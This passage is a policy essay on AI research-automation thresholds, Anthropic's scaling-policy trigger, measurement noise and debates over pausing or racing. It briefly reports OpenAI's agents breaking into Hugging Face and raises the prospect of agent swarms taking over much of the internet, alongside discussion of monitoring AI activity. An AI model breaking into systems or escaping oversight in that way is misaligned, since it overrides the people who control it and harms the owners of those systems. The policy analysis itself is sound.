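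By that standard, a company is in a better position if it keeps a model on its own servers than if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. It can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Delaying a training run is also easy to reverse, since the company can start it later.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, backed by 30 countries, called the same problem for AI an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make some risks impossible to reduce in time. The difficulty soon affected the report's own annual schedule. After nine months, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an interim update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Between January and August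 2025, the length of tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

They also describe how companies handled one version of the dilemma. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards to keep them from helping anyone make biological or similar weapons. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous. Safeguards of this kind are easy to remove if they prove unnecessary, so we can't infer from them what a company would do if caution meant giving up a leading model.

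### Anthropic's threshold

A trigger is a threshold, set in advance, that starts an agreed response when it is crossed. It lets people agree on what to do before they know whether they will have to do it. Suppose a response takes 24 months, 15 of which are spent negotiating and drafting. If governments finish that work beforehand, they need only nine months after the threshold is crossed. If the technology doubles every four months, they can then wait until it reaches 21% of the dangerous level, compared with 1.6% without a trigger.

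Anthropic has set such a threshold for AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet it in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as would have taken two at the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The second way also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

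Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast, since computing power also contributes to progress. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally for software, researchers' work would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. So if staff report in a survey that their productivity has doubled, that does not indicate that the company has crossed the threshold.

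For most of 2026, Anthropic held that it had not crossed the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In September, Anthropic still held that it had not. TheZvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

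METR's November estimate of about 1.9 was too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, in an updated prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

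These statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research programme. Relying on expectations also makes sense. If the technology normally doubles every seven months, at twice that pace it doubles every three and a half months and grows about elevenfold in a year. Anyone who waited for a full year of doubled progress would give a warning only after the elevenfold growth had happened. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February risk report, had already asked for more leading indicators, because research can speed up well before AI does all of the work.

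The response is the weaker part of Anthropic's trigger. Zinner lists plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, improve security, and test more systematically whether models behave as intended. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. After announcing that it had met the threshold, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications", and a trigger saves much less time if the discussion about what to do starts only after the threshold is met.

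On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off the main training of its next model from November until January at the earliest. The decision came before the threshold, although it looks like a response to it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its original prospectus on 26 October.

### How triggers fail

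Noise is the most obvious problem. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a standard error of about 16% on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the true acceleration is either 1.6, which needs no response, or 2.5, which does, and that the higher figure has a 20% chance of being right. Let a needless response cost 1 unit, and let the cost of missing a real acceleration be 1, 10 or 50. The choice of threshold then has these results:

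| Threshold | False alarm if the truth is 1.6 | Missed alarm if the truth is 2.5 | Average cost if a miss costs 1 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 29% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 2.3 | 1% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.61 | 3.0 |

The best threshold falls from 2.3 to 2 and then 1.75 as missed alarms become more harmful. It also depends on the response. An unnecessary audit does little harm, so a government could order one at a low reading and reserve a halt in training for a high one.

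Repeated measurement reduces missed alarms but produces more false ones. Four independent readings a year, each with an 8% risk of a false alarm, give a 29% risk over the year. Requiring two high readings in a row cuts the risk for any pair to under 1% but means waiting another three months, during which a technology with a four-month doubling time grows by about 70%. Real readings share data and methods, so they are less independent than this calculation assumes, and a second reading is a weaker check.

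Better measures would reduce both kinds of error, but much of the available evidence is poor. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much more valuable AI had made their work, and they estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains from AI. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February assessment of the risks from automated research, and considered Anthropic's survey evidence weak.

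Anthropic also defines the threshold, gathers the data and decides whether it has met the threshold. It was preparing to sell shares, and an announcement could have pleased investors who wanted fast progress or worried those who feared regulation, so it isn't obvious which way the company's interests influenced its judgment. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's report, and those forecasts are the kind of evidence on which it based its November decision. Anthropic argues that the details could help others speed up, which is some reason to withhold them from the public but not from a government auditor.

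Other companies' reports on automation are no easier to compare. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that each company reports voluntarily and by its own measures. Anthropic reports the share of its research that AI leads, while OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. Nobody can convert one measure into the other, so a regulator could not base a common trigger on them. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards centre to set a minimum reporting standard quickly.

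Human oversight may also weaken as the trend continues. Anthropic's automated monitors reportedly flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. A trigger that depends on people noticing trouble in such records becomes less reliable as AI takes over more of the work.

### Prepare, slow down or race

Chan and colleagues want governments to build their response in advance and activate it as evidence arrives. They put visibility first because companies use their best models internally before anyone outside sees them. Companies would report how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how they supervise AI, what goes wrong, and how they divide spending between researchers, experiments and AI labour. The spending data would help economists estimate the returns to research effort. Governments would also develop ways to steer or constrain an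 intelligence explosion and prepare society for its effects.

In his September essay, Amodei says he thinks preparation is no longer enough, because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use it well.

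In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Japanese news report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes them in detail. Companies would assess risks before they train or use a new leading model, not only before they release it. They would undergo outside tests and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Authorities could block a model that did not meet the safety standards for its level of capability. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of this waiting period.

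The waiting period would set a minimum for Ord's generation time, the length of one cycle of AI improving AI. If every new model had to wait 90 days, there could be at most four cycles a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait 26. The 14-day wait would hardly slow today's research, given how long training takes. None of these waits would limit the size of each improvement, and a company could keep using older models for research in the meantime.

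If capabilities double every four months, Anthropic's six-week postponement lasts about a third of a doubling time. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it and that he would extend it if safety work fell behind, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see training start, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. But it accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the rest if they are free to publish their findings.

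Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but far too small. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. They disagree largely about how long safety research needs, which nobody has measured.

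An international pause also has a time limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to copy, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. If both countries pause, each still has a reason to cheat, and the other needs time to notice and restart its own programme.

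The time a cheating follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computers. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, and by month 24 the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, which after 18.9 months costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Joint safety research extends that limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never works. The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these limits. Gan's numbers are illustrative and don't measure any real country, but they show why an agreement should also cover new computing power and verification.

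His model also points to a problem with Amodei's waiting period. If the follower keeps racing, a delay before new AI models can take part in research lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raises the world's, because the follower can catch up when AI is already very capable. Gan finds that slowing the follower's research, or the spread of ideas to it, gives the leader more time. This supports the tighter controls on chip exports to China and better protection of model weights that Amodei proposes alongside domestic rules.

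The US administration sees the same rivalry as a reason not to slow down. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express. The main reasons in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan are that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and that bureaucracy shouldn't smother the technology at such an early stage. The administration has also encouraged companies to police themselves, ETV Bharat reports. The White House has nevertheless agreed on an incident hotline with China, and its voluntary accord with AI companies recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

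The AI race is a serious objection to a long halt by one country, as Gan's model confirms, but not to reporting and outside testing, which take little time from research. The objection also depends on the winner being able to control its own AI. If the winner might lose control, both a faster rival and a faster American programme are dangerous.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society does not have to slow AI to keep up with it, because firms and institutions take decades to adopt powerful technologies and there is usually time to respond as problems appear. They favor building resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, through measures such as stronger computer security, protection for whistleblowers and better early warning of pandemics. They prefer this to keeping AI in the hands of a few companies, which they say concentrates power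 and creates single points of failure.

Their case is strongest for dangers that spread through ordinary use, such as fraud or job losses. It is weaker for dangers that arise inside an AI company, where slow adoption elsewhere gives no protection, and for losses that nobody can recover from. Resilience also takes time to build. If a vaccine factory takes two years to build and AI makes a new virus possible in one year, the factory will not be ready in time. A government that prefers resilience to restrictions therefore still has to start building before it knows whether it will need the factory.
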